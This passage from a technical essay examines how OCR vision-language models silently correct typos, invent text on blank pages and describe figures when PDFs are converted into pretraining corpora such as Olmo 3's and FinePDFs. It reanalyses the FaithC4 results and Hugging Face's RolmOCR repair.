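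The other filters use the text or properties of the document. For instance, two of Google's Gemma 3 models checked the opening of each document for personal information. No stage compares the converted text with the page image, so a plausible but wrong name would pass every stage.

Ettinger and colleagues used olmOCR versions 0.1.49 to 0.1.53, which belong to the first generation, so the score of 68.2 describes the converter behind Olmo 3 better than 82.3 does. Those versions probably also ran at the first release's temperature of 0.8. They predate version 0.3.0, the August 2025 release in which Ai2 fixed the hallucinations on blank pages. Reports and theses often have blank pages, for example on the back of the title page, so some invented text very likely entered the pool. How much of it survived the filters is unknown.

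### Natural or synthetic?

Ettinger and colleagues describe the pretraining mix as "carefully-sampled natural data from crawled sources", and their table of its contents lists the PDFs as "Academic documents". They clearly treat the PDF text as natural data, though they don't explicitly call it human-written.

The table for the second stage marks synthetic sources with the word "synth". Twenty of its 24 sources have the mark, including CraneMath, for which Ai2 had the language model Qwen3 rewrite mathematical web pages. The PDFs don't have the mark, although a model produced their tokens from human documents too, as with CraneMath. The third stage has entries such as "olmOCR PDFs + synth", where the mark refers only to the added exercises.

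Ai2 seems to distinguish CraneMath from olmOCR by purpose. The CraneMath prompt calls for new wording, while olmOCR is supposed to return the wording on the page. That distinction is reasonable, and Ai2 doesn't hide the conversion. The report explains it, and the source's name, "olmOCR science PDFs", includes the converter's.

The main pretraining mix lists no synthetic sources, but if everything a model wrote counts as synthetic, the PDFs alone bring the share to about 13.6%. By contrast, the web pages from Common Crawl, which make up three quarters of the mix, went through Resiliparse, a program that extracts text from a page's code.

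Most of the 805 billion tokens presumably match what the authors wrote. At a hypothetical rate of one silent change per thousand tokens, olmOCR would have altered 805 million of them. Estimating the real rate requires pages whose exact text is known in advance, which the FaithC4 test uses.

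## The FaithC4 test: do models copy a page or correct it?

A benchmark's reference transcriptions don't always preserve a page's typos. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) generated its reference answers mainly with a Qwen model, which may have corrected some typos.

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues at Amazon avoided this problem by making their own pages. To build their benchmark, FaithC4, they added typos to plain text and then turned the altered text into page images, so the correct answer is the text with the typos included.

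### Pages with known typos

The text comes from C4, a public collection of web pages, and its multilingual version. It fills 500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean pages, 1,455 in all, in clean 9-point type. Besides the original, each page has versions with three kinds of damage:

- **Scrambled letters:** the letters inside a word change order, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd".
- **Look-alike letters:** similar shapes replace the right ones, as in "stsndord".
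- **Random letters:** the whole word turns into something like "xkpmewqi".

Chinese pages have no scrambled version because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. Each kind of damage changes about 5% of the characters on a page. An average English page has 599 words. Depending on the version, about 44 of them are scrambled, 46 have look-alike letters or 25 are random.

Lee and colleagues tested 15 systems: two traditional OCR engines (Tesseract and docTR), five VLMs specialized in OCR and eight general-purpose VLMs. They told the general-purpose models to extract all the text and didn't mention typos. A system that only copied the page would do equally well on the original and altered versions.

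### How much worse the transcriptions got

The main result is how many percentage points each system's WER rises from the original pages to the altered ones. On English pages, WER rose by less than 0.8 points for the traditional engines, 0.1 to 3.4 for the OCR-specialized VLMs, and up to 6.9 for the general-purpose VLMs. InternVL3.5-4B had the 6.9-point rise, and no other general-purpose model went above 3.5. Google's Gemini-3-Flash was the exception among the general-purpose models, with a rise of at most 0.23 points, comparable to traditional OCR.

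Lee and colleagues conclude that the damage increases with the strength of a system's language prior. That fits the English averages, but they didn't measure the prior separately, and Gemini-3-Flash presumably has a strong one. Knowing whether a system is specialist or general-purpose also doesn't reliably predict its individual result. olmOCR-2, a specialist, rose by as much as 3.4 points, while the general-purpose GPT-5.4-mini never rose by more than 2.0.

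They also write that the ranking of the three classes holds in all three languages, but their figures don't support this well. On Korean pages with random letters, Tesseract had the largest rise of any system, 3.6 points, and it already got 40% of the words wrong on unaltered pages. On Chinese pages with random characters, five VLMs had a smaller rise than Tesseract.

### How many typos the models fixed

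Any kind of error can raise WER, so to isolate rewriting, Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on scrambled English words by whether the output restored the original word, stayed close to the typo, loosely resembled it or was unrelated to either. Of olmOCR-2's errors, 58.6% restored the original word.

Such figures must be shares of the errors, though the paper's prose reads as if they were shares of all altered words. It says, for instance, that Qwen3.5-4B rewrites 27.4% of them. The four categories add up to 100%, and none of them is for words that the system copied correctly. If the figures were shares of all altered words, docTR would have misread every scrambled word, but another table in the paper gives its error rate on those words as 0.8%.

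The share of all scrambled words that olmOCR-2 restored is therefore its error rate on those words multiplied by the share of errors that were restorations:

4.81% × 58.63% ≈ 2.8%

That is about one scrambled word in 35. The same calculation for every system gives the last column below.

| System | Class | Rise in WER, scrambled pages (points) | Scrambled words wrong (%) | Share of those errors that restore the original (%) | Scrambled words restored (%) |
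|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 6.9 | 10.4 | 46.4 | 4.8 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR VLM | 3.4 | 4.8 | 58.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemma4-E2B | General VLM | 3.4 | 5.5 | 35.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | 3.3 | 4.0 | 31.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma4-E4B | General VLM | 2.4 | 3.9 | 30.3 | 1.2 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | OCR VLM | 1.4 | 2.0 | 53.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General VLM | 2.3 | 3.0 | 27.4 | 0.8 |
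| GPT-5.4-mini | General VLM | 1.9 | 3.4 | 24.0 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | OCR VLM | 2.5 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | OCR VLM | 3.2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR VLM | 0.6 | 1.2 | 16.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | General VLM | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General VLM | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| docTR | Traditional OCR | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

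All of the VLMs copied most of the scrambled words as printed. The two traditional engines and Gemini-3-Flash restored none.

### Errors on the untouched words

Typos also made the models worse at reading the words around them. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on original English pages, but 2.93% of the *unaltered* words wrong on scrambled pages. This 7.3-fold increase was the largest among the general-purpose VLMs. olmOCR-2's error rate rose even more, from 0.42% to 3.76%, a factor of nine. The traditional engines' error rates rose by factors of between 1.2 and 2.7 across the three kinds of damage.

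Because a page has far more unaltered words than altered ones, this spillover dominates the totals. For olmOCR-2, an average scrambled page works out as follows:

| Words | Number | Error rate | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 44 | 4.81% | 2.1, of which 1.2 restore the original |
| Unaltered, on the scrambled page | 555 | 3.76% | 20.9 |
| The same 555 at the original page's error rate | 555 | 0.42% | 2.3 |

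About nine in ten errors on the scrambled page are on unaltered words, so the rise in WER mostly reflects spillover and is a poor measure of how often a model corrects typos.

Lee and colleagues don't break down the spillover errors by type. On scrambled pages, olmOCR-2 made about 20 more word errors per page but only about 52 more character errors. That is two or three characters per wrong word, so most of these errors are probably slips within words rather than missing passages.

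This may be because a VLM predicts each word partly from the text it has already written, and garbled text makes the next word harder to predict. Liang and colleagues saw something similar when they put absurd but readable words into ordinary sentences. One sentence said that things had been "breadboxed" in the "Squeaker" and wouldn't be "rebound" here. DeepSeek-OCR changed "Squeaker" to "Square" and "rebound" to "rebroadcast". "Rebound" is a normal English word and was clearly printed, but it was unlikely in that sentence. Inserting such words lowered the model's precision by 11 points at its highest compression and by less than one point when it had more visual tokens per page.

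### Inside one model

Lee and colleagues also looked for where in Qwen3-VL-4B rewriting begins. The model has 36 layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages, asked the model which word it was, and repeated this with the three altered versions. They then compared the model's internal numbers for the altered and original word, using a similarity score on which 1 means that the two sets point in the same direction.

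The similarity stayed above 0.999 up to layer 12 and then fell. At the last layer it averaged 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alike letters and 0.32 for random ones. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of the look-alike ones and none of the random ones.

Lee and colleagues also measured attention, the weight the model gives to each part of the image. At one early layer, a scrambled word got about twice as much attention as the original. They infer that the model detects the odd spelling and overrides it anyway.

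How far the internal numbers had moved seemed to matter more. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model restored, 19 were in the quarter with the highest similarity at the last layer. The paper gives the rewriting rate in that quarter as 4.66%, but this is 19 divided by all the roughly 408 scrambled words. The rate within the quarter is about 19%.

This pattern may not explain much, because the model uses the last layer's numbers to choose its next token. If it is about to output "problem" for both "problem" and "prbolem", those numbers will be similar. A better test would be whether similarity at an earlier layer predicts which words the model restores.

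The model restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 with eight or more. Lee and colleagues call this a sharp cutoff, but the 3% is two words out of 63, and zero out of 138 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. A gradual decline seems just as likely, since scrambling a long word usually moves more letters. The newsletter's "Cathrine" has eight letters and is missing only one, so its length probably wouldn't stop a model from correcting it.

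Attention looks more important in work on signs and other text in photographs. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited a "MOTEL" sign to read "MMOTEL", and models still answered "MOTEL". Within a model, the layers that paid more attention to the text were less inclined toward the wrong answer. Mixing a tenth of the most attentive layer's output into the last layer raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 48.3 to 53.8 on a test of 1,730 items, on which people score 96.8. The finding about layers is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, which came from comparing words. The improvement after changing the model is also better evidence of a cause than a correlation is, but it was modest, and another model, LLaVA-NeXT, improved by only 0.6 points.

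### Telling the model not to correct

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding to the prompt a warning that the page might contain typos and an instruction to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared. On scrambled pages, this cut the rise in WER from 2.04 to 1.07 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.48 to 1.04 for Qwen3.5-4B.

The instruction seemed to have a cost. On unaltered pages, Qwen3-VL-4B's WER went from 0.29% to 0.66%. If a fraction *f* of the pages in a corpus were as damaged as the scrambled ones, the instruction would reduce total errors only when

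0.66 + 1.07*f* < 0.29 + 2.04*f*, or *f* > 38%

Hardly any real corpus is that full of typos. A corpus builder might still accept more errors overall to get fewer silent ones, but the trial reports only WER, not how many typos the models restored.

The second trial kept the instruction and switched on the models' reasoning mode. Neither model wrote any reasoning, so the trial is weak evidence about whether reasoning would help. Yet Qwen3-VL-4B's WER on unaltered pages dropped back to 0.29%, which suggests that the instruction's apparent harm depends on small details of the setup. The baselines also vary. With the ordinary prompt, the same model's WER rose by 3.31 points on scrambled pages in the main experiment, but by 2.04 points in the baseline for these trials. That difference is larger than the one the instruction made. The instruction probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

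### An archive where the error rate misleads

The Uruguayan pages that Gardella and colleagues studied are a harder test. They come from a microfilm archive of more than three million pages, mostly typewritten reports from the dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The scans are pure black and white, with heavy noise and overlapping marks.

The best VLM, Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, had a median CER of 1.7%. On a page of 2,000 characters, that is 34 wrong characters, enough to replace four seven-letter surnames completely. Gardella and colleagues found that models altered names and also swapped one country for another in sentences that still read well.

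Qwen 3.6's median CER was less than a third of docTR's, but its mean was slightly worse, at 11.2% compared with 10.2%. On a few pages, VLMs skipped large parts of the text or repeated themselves endlessly, often after a row of dots. A failed page like this raises the mean enormously and is easy to spot, whereas a false name barely affects the mean or the median.

Models also filled in what they couldn't read. The prompt told them to write "[ilegible]" for unreadable text, but for one such patch, most of the VLMs shown wrote plausible words instead. Each wrote different words, so the words can't have come from the image. Gardella and colleagues give examples of these failures without counting them, so their study shows that the problem occurs in a real archive but not how often.

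### Leaving a gap

Filling an unreadable gap is a different failure from overriding a clear typo. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for the first, KIE-HVQA, with 400 test items based on receipts, identity cards and similar documents in which some characters are blurred or covered. A model has to copy the clear characters, include and flag the damaged ones that a person could still recognize, and leave a space for the rest. If the "ti" in "Beautiful" is completely hidden, the right answer is "Beau", a gap and "ful", even though the word is easy to guess.

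The benchmark scores the clear characters, the damaged ones and the final answer by their similarity to the correct text. GPT-4o averaged 30.2 out of 100 across the three scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 35.0. He and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the task, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning with a reward based on the same three scores. Its average was 52.2 after the first stage and 58.1 after the second, and its results on ordinary OCR tests hardly changed.

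This shows that training can teach a model to leave gaps. The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative, because the smaller model had been trained on this unusual answer format. GPT-4o scored lower on the clear characters (22.8) than on the damaged ones (36.1). Since it reads clear print well, the low score probably has much to do with trouble sorting characters into the required categories.

### How far the FaithC4 numbers carry over

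FaithC4's typos are artificial, and its pages are cleaner than most scans. These limits don't all push in the same direction.

- Forty-four scrambled words on a 599-word page is far more than an ordinary document contains. The spillover on a page with one or two typos is probably much smaller.
- Most real typos are milder than these. A dropped or doubled letter leaves a word closer to its correct form than a full scramble does, so a model may be *more* likely to restore it.
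- Faded or blurred print should leave more to the language prior than these clean pages do.

If a typical document has one typo every 200 words and olmOCR-2 corrects 2.8% of them, it would make roughly 14 silent corrections per 100,000 words. Ordinary misreadings are more common, at about 250 per 100,000 words on unaltered English pages. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of those misreadings look like plausible text, and they didn't test the first-generation olmOCR that converted the PDFs for Olmo 3.

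The one check on real documents used 150 PDFs about product compliance, from which systems had to extract ten-character product codes. VLMs that read the pages directly had a median score of 68.6%, against 93.5% when an OCR system first transcribed the page and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then found the codes. Much of that gap could be due to Claude, which is probably better at finding things than the small VLMs. Comparing the transcribers with one another is fairer, because Claude did the second step for all of them. MinerU2.5-Pro led with 99.1%, followed by LightOnOCR-2 at 98.4%, docTR at 96.1%, olmOCR-2 at 93.5% and Tesseract at 86.4%. A traditional engine can still misread codes even if it never corrects a typo.

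### Is correcting typos a bad thing?

Someone building a training corpus might welcome the corrections. Changing "prbolem" to "problem" loses very little, since the writer meant "problem", and it gives the language model another example of the normal spelling. But users will make typos too, so a model probably benefits from seeing some in training.

The better argument for tolerating rewriting is that VLMs can make fewer errors overall. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with TrOCR, a model built only for reading text, on about 10,000 lines of historical English print, mostly from the eighteenth century. They first trained both on some 195,000 lines whose transcriptions kept the original spelling. Qwen got 2.5% of words wrong and TrOCR 3.9%. TrOCR sometimes lost its place, turning "lords of, see Lords" into "jects of, see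 hards". Vesalainen and colleagues think Qwen's lower error rate may outweigh its drawbacks even for scholarly editions, provided editors know what to watch for.

Those drawbacks remained after training on faithful transcriptions. Qwen turned "Antient history" into "Ancient history" and "imploy" into "employ". It also wrote "merely enforced" where the book had "rigorously enforced", which nearly reverses the meaning. An editor with the page can catch this, but nobody checked the PDFs in Olmo 3 this way.

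Silent correction is also a poor way to clean text. On the scrambled FaithC4 pages, olmOCR-2 restored 1.2 of 44 typos per page and made about 18 more errors than usual on the surrounding words, or roughly 15 new errors for every typo it fixed. The ratio would differ on pages with fewer typos, but the model left 97% of the typos uncorrected, so it isn't much use as a corrector.

And for some kinds of text, even a plausible correction does real harm:

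As with "Cathrine", the more common spelling of a name may be the wrong one. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) cites a study of digitized birth certificates in which models trained to transcribe and standardize middle names could invent them for people who had none.

Variation in spelling and dialect is part of what an old text records. A linguistic atlas of late medieval English lists 45 forms of "it", 64 of "she" and more than 500 of "through", according to *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (2025). A model trained only on modernized copies would see only one form of each word. Standardizing can also change the meaning. In one medieval Latin text, a model expanded the abbreviation "dia" to *diaconus*, a deacon, when it stood for *diabolus*, the devil.

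Context rarely shows which digit is right in a number or code. If a converter changes 1912 to 1921, the sentence is just as fluent, and a spelling checker won't flag it.

Correcting typos can make text about errors meaningless. Lee and colleagues report that a VLM shown a misspelling of "problem" will often return the correct spelling. If a converter corrected the misspelling in their paper, the example would describe a VLM that is shown "problem" and often returns "problem".

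A builder who wants standard spelling can have a second, text-only model correct the transcription afterward, as Qwen3's developers did with text from PDFs. The builder can limit this step to documents where spelling carries little information, and can undo it if they keep the uncorrected version. If the converter itself corrects spelling as it transcribes, the builder can recover the original spelling only by converting the page again.

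## FinePDFs: invented text on blank and picture-only pages

Every page in the FaithC4 test is full of text. The correct transcription of a blank or picture-only page is empty, since Li and colleagues define OCR as transcription in which evidence in the image supports every element of the output. Poznanski and colleagues mention that olmOCR invented text on blank pages, but give no example or rate. Hugging Face published both for FinePDFs, which contains 475 million documents and about 2.9 trillion tokens.

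The company released the corpus in September 2025 and later explained its construction in a blog post dated January 6, 2025. The year must be a mistake, because the post cites the Olmo 3 paper from December 2025. The PDF Association's newsletter *HuggingFace echoes SafeDocs* (2026) dates the post to January 6, 2026.

### Sorting 1.29 billion files

The files came from 105 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between 2013 and February 2025. For most of that time the archive cut off files at one megabyte, which is small for a PDF with pictures. Hugging Face tried to re-download about 300 million truncated PDFs and recovered 137 million. After the team removed exact copies and corrupted files, 1.29 billion PDFs remained.

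Early checks suggested that a VLM would produce the best text, but running one on every page was far beyond the budget. The team therefore used a VLM only for files that needed OCR, and Docling for the rest. Docling ran without an OCR engine, so it could output only text already embedded in the file.

A classifier chose the path. It used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and based its decision on properties of the whole file and of eight randomly chosen pages. On labeled files held back from training, its F1 score was 0.71. F1 combines two rates:

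F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of files sent to OCR that need it, and recall is the share of files needing OCR that the classifier sends there. An F1 of 0.71 could mean that both are 71%, or that recall is 90% and precision is 59%. MinerU's rule scored 0.67, but the test set probably had only 30 to 45 files that needed OCR, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Hugging Face then adjusted the classifier to favor recall as far as the budget allowed.

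If a scan goes to Docling by mistake, its pages come out empty or with whatever errors are in the hidden text layer. If a file with good embedded text goes to the VLM, the model writes words that a parser could have copied, and it may change or invent some of them. Favoring recall means accepting more of these unnecessary transcriptions.

Of 1,388 labeled files that Common Crawl hadn't truncated, 144 (about 10%) needed OCR. The classifier sent 21% of untruncated files to the VLM, so the published counts suggest that at least about half of the files it sent didn't need OCR. Truncated files skipped the classifier. According to Hugging Face's dataset card, all of them went to the VLM after being downloaded again, although only 83 of the 232 in the labeled sample needed OCR.

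| Files | Sent to the VLM | Needed OCR (estimate) | Had text to copy (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not truncated | 238 million | at most 120 million | at least 118 million |
| Truncated, downloaded again | 131 million | 47 million | 84 million |
| Total | 369 million | at most 167 million | at least 202 million |

The estimates assume that the labeled files are typical of the whole collection, and Hugging Face doesn't explain how it picked them. If they are typical, the VLM transcribed at least 200 million files that already had usable text. Hugging Face might not count this as a loss, since it considered VLM transcriptions better, but it means that VLM text in the corpus isn't limited to scans. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on the Italian text in FinePDFs, wrongly presents the VLM as the route for "image-only pages".

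The PDF Association also criticizes the blog post for calling extraction from PDFs a "nightmare" without mentioning tagged PDFs. These files include labels for headings, paragraphs and other parts, so a converter that used the tags would have to infer less of the structure.

### RolmOCR

The VLM was *RolmOCR*, made by Reducto, a company that sells document-processing software. Reducto fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer base model than the first olmOCR used, on the same GPT-4o transcriptions that olmOCR was trained on. It also rotated about 15% of the training pages so that the model would handle crooked scans better.

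RolmOCR's most important change from olmOCR was removing anchor text, the embedded text that olmOCR received along with the page image. This made prompts shorter and the model faster. Examples in Reducto's *Introducing RolmOCR* (2025) show that removing it could help or hurt accuracy. RolmOCR correctly read "DCLM" on a handwritten note, where olmOCR had read "OCLM", possibly because of corrupted embedded data. On an academic paper, RolmOCR left out a table's subtitle that olmOCR had included.

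The missing anchor text could matter more for a blank page in a digitally made file. An empty list of embedded text is a good hint that there is nothing to transcribe, but RolmOCR never receives that list. A bug in the code that loaded olmOCR's dataset left blank pages out of its training. RolmOCR's training may have lacked them too, but it is unknown whether Reducto's code had the same bug.

### An essay from an empty page

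While reading RolmOCR's output, the Hugging Face team noticed fluent passages from pages that were blank or mostly graphics. The passages always began with "The". In the published example, the page is blank apart from decorative handwriting. RolmOCR returned a three-paragraph, 156-word essay beginning "The network of connections in the image". According to the essay, each node stands for a person or organization, and the picture has "vibrant colors". It ends with the claim that understanding such networks will help create sustainable communities for future generations.

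This may happen because of how the model generates text. At the first token, it can either end the text or write something. If it has rarely seen an empty transcription in training, it will give ending a low probability, and "The" is a very common way to start an English sentence. With no print on the page to constrain the output, the model can then continue for paragraphs from its language prior. Reducto's standard prompt doesn't help, because it is an instruction to return the document's plain text, with no mention of blank pages.

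The essay also reads like an answer to a request to interpret a picture. The base model had learned to describe images before Reducto trained it to transcribe them, so RolmOCR may be describing the page instead of transcribing it. If so, the description is wrong, because the page has no network.

If the second page of the newsletter were a drawing of the river with no words, RolmOCR might write "The river in the image represents the enduring bond between a community and its past." In the corpus, that sentence would directly follow the chronicle's remark about eels, as if the newsletter's author had written it.

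### The repair and its gaps

Hugging Face had no time to train a special image classifier, and checking every page with a large vision model would have cost too much, so it used a cheaper two-step method. A program first selected pages whose text began with "The". The team then gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the image of each selected page and asked it about the page instead of asking for a transcription. If the model classified the page as blank or purely graphic, the team deleted the text.

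The second step is essential because many real pages begin with "The". Two of the five RolmOCR documents previewed on the dataset card do, including a government ordinance from 1975. If 2% of ordinary pages begin this way and 0.1% of all pages are invented, the first step finds 20 real pages for every invented one. Unlike the Olmo 3 filters, the second step also checks the page itself.

Still, the repair can only find inventions that begin with "The". The claim that they always do is hard to assess, because the team noticed the pattern while reading a limited amount of output and then searched for it. A passage beginning "This image shows" would never have reached the second model. The repair may also miss inventions in other languages, though perhaps fewer than one might expect. RolmOCR transcribes each page separately, so nothing on a blank page in a Spanish report indicates the language,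 and the model might well start with "The" there too. A picture with a few Spanish words on it is more likely to produce a passage in Spanish.

Pages with a little real text are a bigger worry. If RolmOCR copied the caption under a photograph and then invented two paragraphs about it, the text would begin with the caption and the search would miss it. Even if the caption started with "The" and the search found the page, the second model could correctly answer that the page isn't blank, and the invented paragraphs would stay.

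The checker, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could also make mistakes. Reducto fine-tuned it to make RolmOCR, so the two models may misread some of the same pages. Such errors should be fairly rare, because deciding whether a page has any text is much easier than transcribing it. Hugging Face reports no test of how much invented text the repair caught or how many real pages it deleted.

Hugging Face's estimate that the problem affected about 0.1% of pages therefore covers only one recognizable kind of invention. It leaves out single-word changes, such as "Catherine", and invented sentences on pages that do have text. The company warns in its dataset card that RolmOCR's text may still contain hallucinations, misspelled words and omissions, especially in languages for which the model had little training data.

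### How many pages that is

Hugging Face doesn't give a total number of pages, but it cites an earlier corpus of PDFs from Common Crawl, CCpdf, which had 14.5 million pages in 1.1 million files. That is about 13.2 pages per file. RolmOCR successfully processed 318 million files, so the estimate is:

318.2 million files × 13.2 pages × 0.1% ≈ 4.2 million pages

This assumes that the files were about as long as CCpdf's and that the 0.1% refers to pages RolmOCR transcribed. The five RolmOCR documents previewed on the card average 12.6 pages, which is consistent with the first assumption, but five is a small sample. Truncated files are probably longer than average because they exceeded the archive's size limit. The 0.1% is also rounded, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 million to 8 million pages.

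Deduplication and filtering later cut the collection to 39% of the extracted documents. If the affected documents were kept at the same rate, about 1.6 million invented pages would have reached the finished corpus without the repair. If each were as long as the published essay, roughly 200 tokens, they would have made up about 0.01% of the corpus's tokens. If the repair missed one in twenty, about 80,000 of these pages remain.

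That is a tiny share of the corpus, but the rate of conversion errors could be higher in the part used to train a particular model. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a possible example, a training mix for a Slovene model in which FinePDFs text in Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian and Slovenian supplies 8 billion tokens, or 40% of the total. Slovenian has far less text available than English, so the card's warning about errors in such languages probably applies here, though how much worse the errors are is unknown.

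### Loops and missing pages

RolmOCR sometimes repeated the same text until it reached its limit of about 8,000 tokens. Hugging Face added a checker that looked for repeated characters, words and lines as the model wrote. Speed rose from 4.1 to 5.17 pages a second, which means that about a fifth of the processing time had gone to repetition.

The team removed pages with detected loops, along with pages that hit the length limit or failed for other reasons. This keeps the repeated text out of the corpus, but it also discards any correct text before the loop and leaves the document missing a page. About 14% of the files sent to RolmOCR also failed entirely during extraction, compared with 1% of those sent to Docling. The team doesn't break these failures down by cause, so it isn't clear how many were due to loops rather than damaged or otherwise difficult files.

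### What the benchmarks registered

To compare versions of the corpus, Hugging Face trained a separate small language model (1.67 billion parameters) on about 36 billion tokens of each, then ranked the models on tests of reading, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and tables.

One comparison tested ways of handling the tables from Docling's path, many of which had misaligned columns or missing headers. The version with every table removed scored best, but the team suspected that this was partly because only two of its tests needed tables. It chose the runner-up, which kept the tables and cleaned up the faulty ones. That was sensible, because removing a report's tables makes the copy less faithful to the report, even if it raises the benchmark score.

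Another comparison dealt with text that Docling had copied out of pictures, as opposed to figure descriptions written by a model. The best setting kept this text only if more than 80% of its characters were letters. In the newsletter, the chart's labels are "0 20 40 1900 1910 1920 Eels landed (tons)". Only 14 of their 41 characters (34%) are letters, so this rule would delete them. All the settings scored about the same, including one that removed all text from pictures.

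The comparison most relevant to fidelity filtered text by extraction quality. Qwen3-235B, a large language model, graded about 300,000 samples from 0 to 3. A sample with any garbage characters got a 0, even if 90% of it was perfectly readable, and clean text with no formatting problems got a 3. A smaller model learned to predict these grades. Keeping only text that scored at least 2.5 removed 64% of the material, yet the resulting language model was "nearly indistinguishable" from one trained without the filter.

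Extraction quality may still matter despite this result. The filter may have removed useful mathematics and tables along with the damaged text, so the gains and losses canceled out. Hugging Face also notes that its tests don't cover expert-level knowledge, where a garbled formula would be likely to matter. But if removing nearly two-thirds of a corpus based on visible quality barely changes the scores, we can't expect them to reveal much rarer problems. RolmOCR produced about a quarter of the extracted files. If 0.1% of their pages contained invented text, a 36-billion-token training run would include at most about 9 million invented tokens if those pages were of ordinary length, and fewer if they were as short as the published essay.

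The quality grades can't detect invented text either, because neither grader received the page image. The essay about networks has no garbage characters or formatting problems, so it should get a 3. A faithful copy of an old, badly scanned text layer could easily get a 0. A corpus builder who filtered by these grades to improve fidelity might remove real text and keep the invented essay.

OCR benchmarks compare a model's output with the page, but they didn't reveal the problem either. The team chose RolmOCR after testing models on three of these benchmarks in May 2025, and found the invented essays only later, by reading the output. Gardella and colleagues note that many such benchmarks consist mostly of clean, modern documents, so higher scores may partly reflect a model's skill at exploiting regularities in language. The same skill leads a model to invent an essay when the page is blank.

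Reading output worked because the essays are so obviously out of place, but it takes patience. For a problem that affects 0.1% of pages, someone has to read about 3,000 random pages to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Comparing the same 3,000 pages with their original images would take longer, but it would also reveal altered names, invented endings and passages that begin with a different word. A corpus builder would then have an error rate for all of these, which neither the benchmark scores nor the 0.1% estimate can provide.

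## Model-written descriptions of figures and charts

RolmOCR wrote its essays about picture-only pages without being asked to describe them. Other converters describe pictures because their developers want them to, but a text corpus doesn't include the pictures, so a reader of the corpus can't check the descriptions against them.

### Four ways to convert a chart

When a converter reaches a figure, it can drop it, keep its loose labels, save it as an image and link to it, or have a model describe it. For the eel chart in the newsletter, the corpus would get one of these:

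| Choice | Text in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Drop | (nothing) |
| Keep the labels | 0 20 40 1900 1910 1920 Eels landed (tons) |
| Link | `![](figure_1.png)` |
| Describe | The bar chart shows a steady decline in eels landed, from 40 tons in 1900 to 10 tons in 1920. |

Dropping the chart adds nothing false, but it leaves the newsletter with no information about landings. In a longer report, it can also leave phrases like "as the chart shows" with no chart to refer to.

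The labels mean little without the bars, and later cleaning can delete them or pair them wrongly. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) includes a prompt for cleaning scientific pretraining text with a model. The model has to find runs of five or more consecutive lines of one to three words each, which are often the remains of tables or diagrams, and repair them or, if it can't, delete them. The eel chart makes seven such lines when each label is on its own line. The text alone doesn't show which number belongs to which year. A model that paired them in order would turn the decline into a rise, with 0 tons in 1900, 20 in 1910 and 40 in 1920.

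In *PERELMAN* (2025), a pipeline for combining results from scientific papers, Docling saves each figure in a folder, keeps the author's caption if there is one, and puts a link to the image in the text. A vision model later extracts data from the figure using the caption and about 1,000 characters on either side of each mention of the figure. This works well when the images stay with the text, but in a text-only corpus only the file name of the image remains.

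Only the description conveys the decline, but it can be wrong. The model might misread the last bar as 15 tons. If the 1910 bar were as tall as the 1900 one, "steady decline" would be an invented trend. The model might also add "because of overfishing", a cause the chart doesn't show.

Common filters can favor the description over the labels. Hugging Face's rule for text in pictures would delete the labels because too few of their characters are letters. Ettinger and colleagues removed documents from Olmo 3's PDF collection if more than 20% of their content was numbers. If that filter counts words, it would remove the newsletter with its labels, where 6 of 29 words (21%) are numbers, but keep the version with the model's sentence instead, where 4 of 40 (10%) are.

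### What converters do by default

The first version of olmOCR was designed to avoid descriptions. The output format let GPT-4o, which wrote the training transcriptions, return no text for a page with nothing to transcribe, so that it wouldn't describe a picture instead. The bug that left blank pages out of training probably removed many of these empty answers too, so olmOCR may have learned little from them. The option also doesn't address pages like the newsletter's, which has both text and a chart.

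Version 2 asks for descriptions. GPT-4.1's transcriptions for it include "basic alt text for images", as Poznanski and colleagues mention briefly. Alt text is a short description of a picture, which web authors add mainly for people who use screen readers. The official model card, Ai2's *olmOCR-2-7B-1025-FP8*, names the function that builds the prompt but doesn't give the wording. A company that hosts the model prints the default prompt in Doubleword's *olmOCR 2 7B 1025*. It tells the model to label any figures or charts with alt text and a file name that contains the figure's position and size. For the eel chart, the output might be:

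`![Bar chart of eels landed, falling from 40 tons in 1900 to 10 tons in 1920](page_90_310_420_260.png)`

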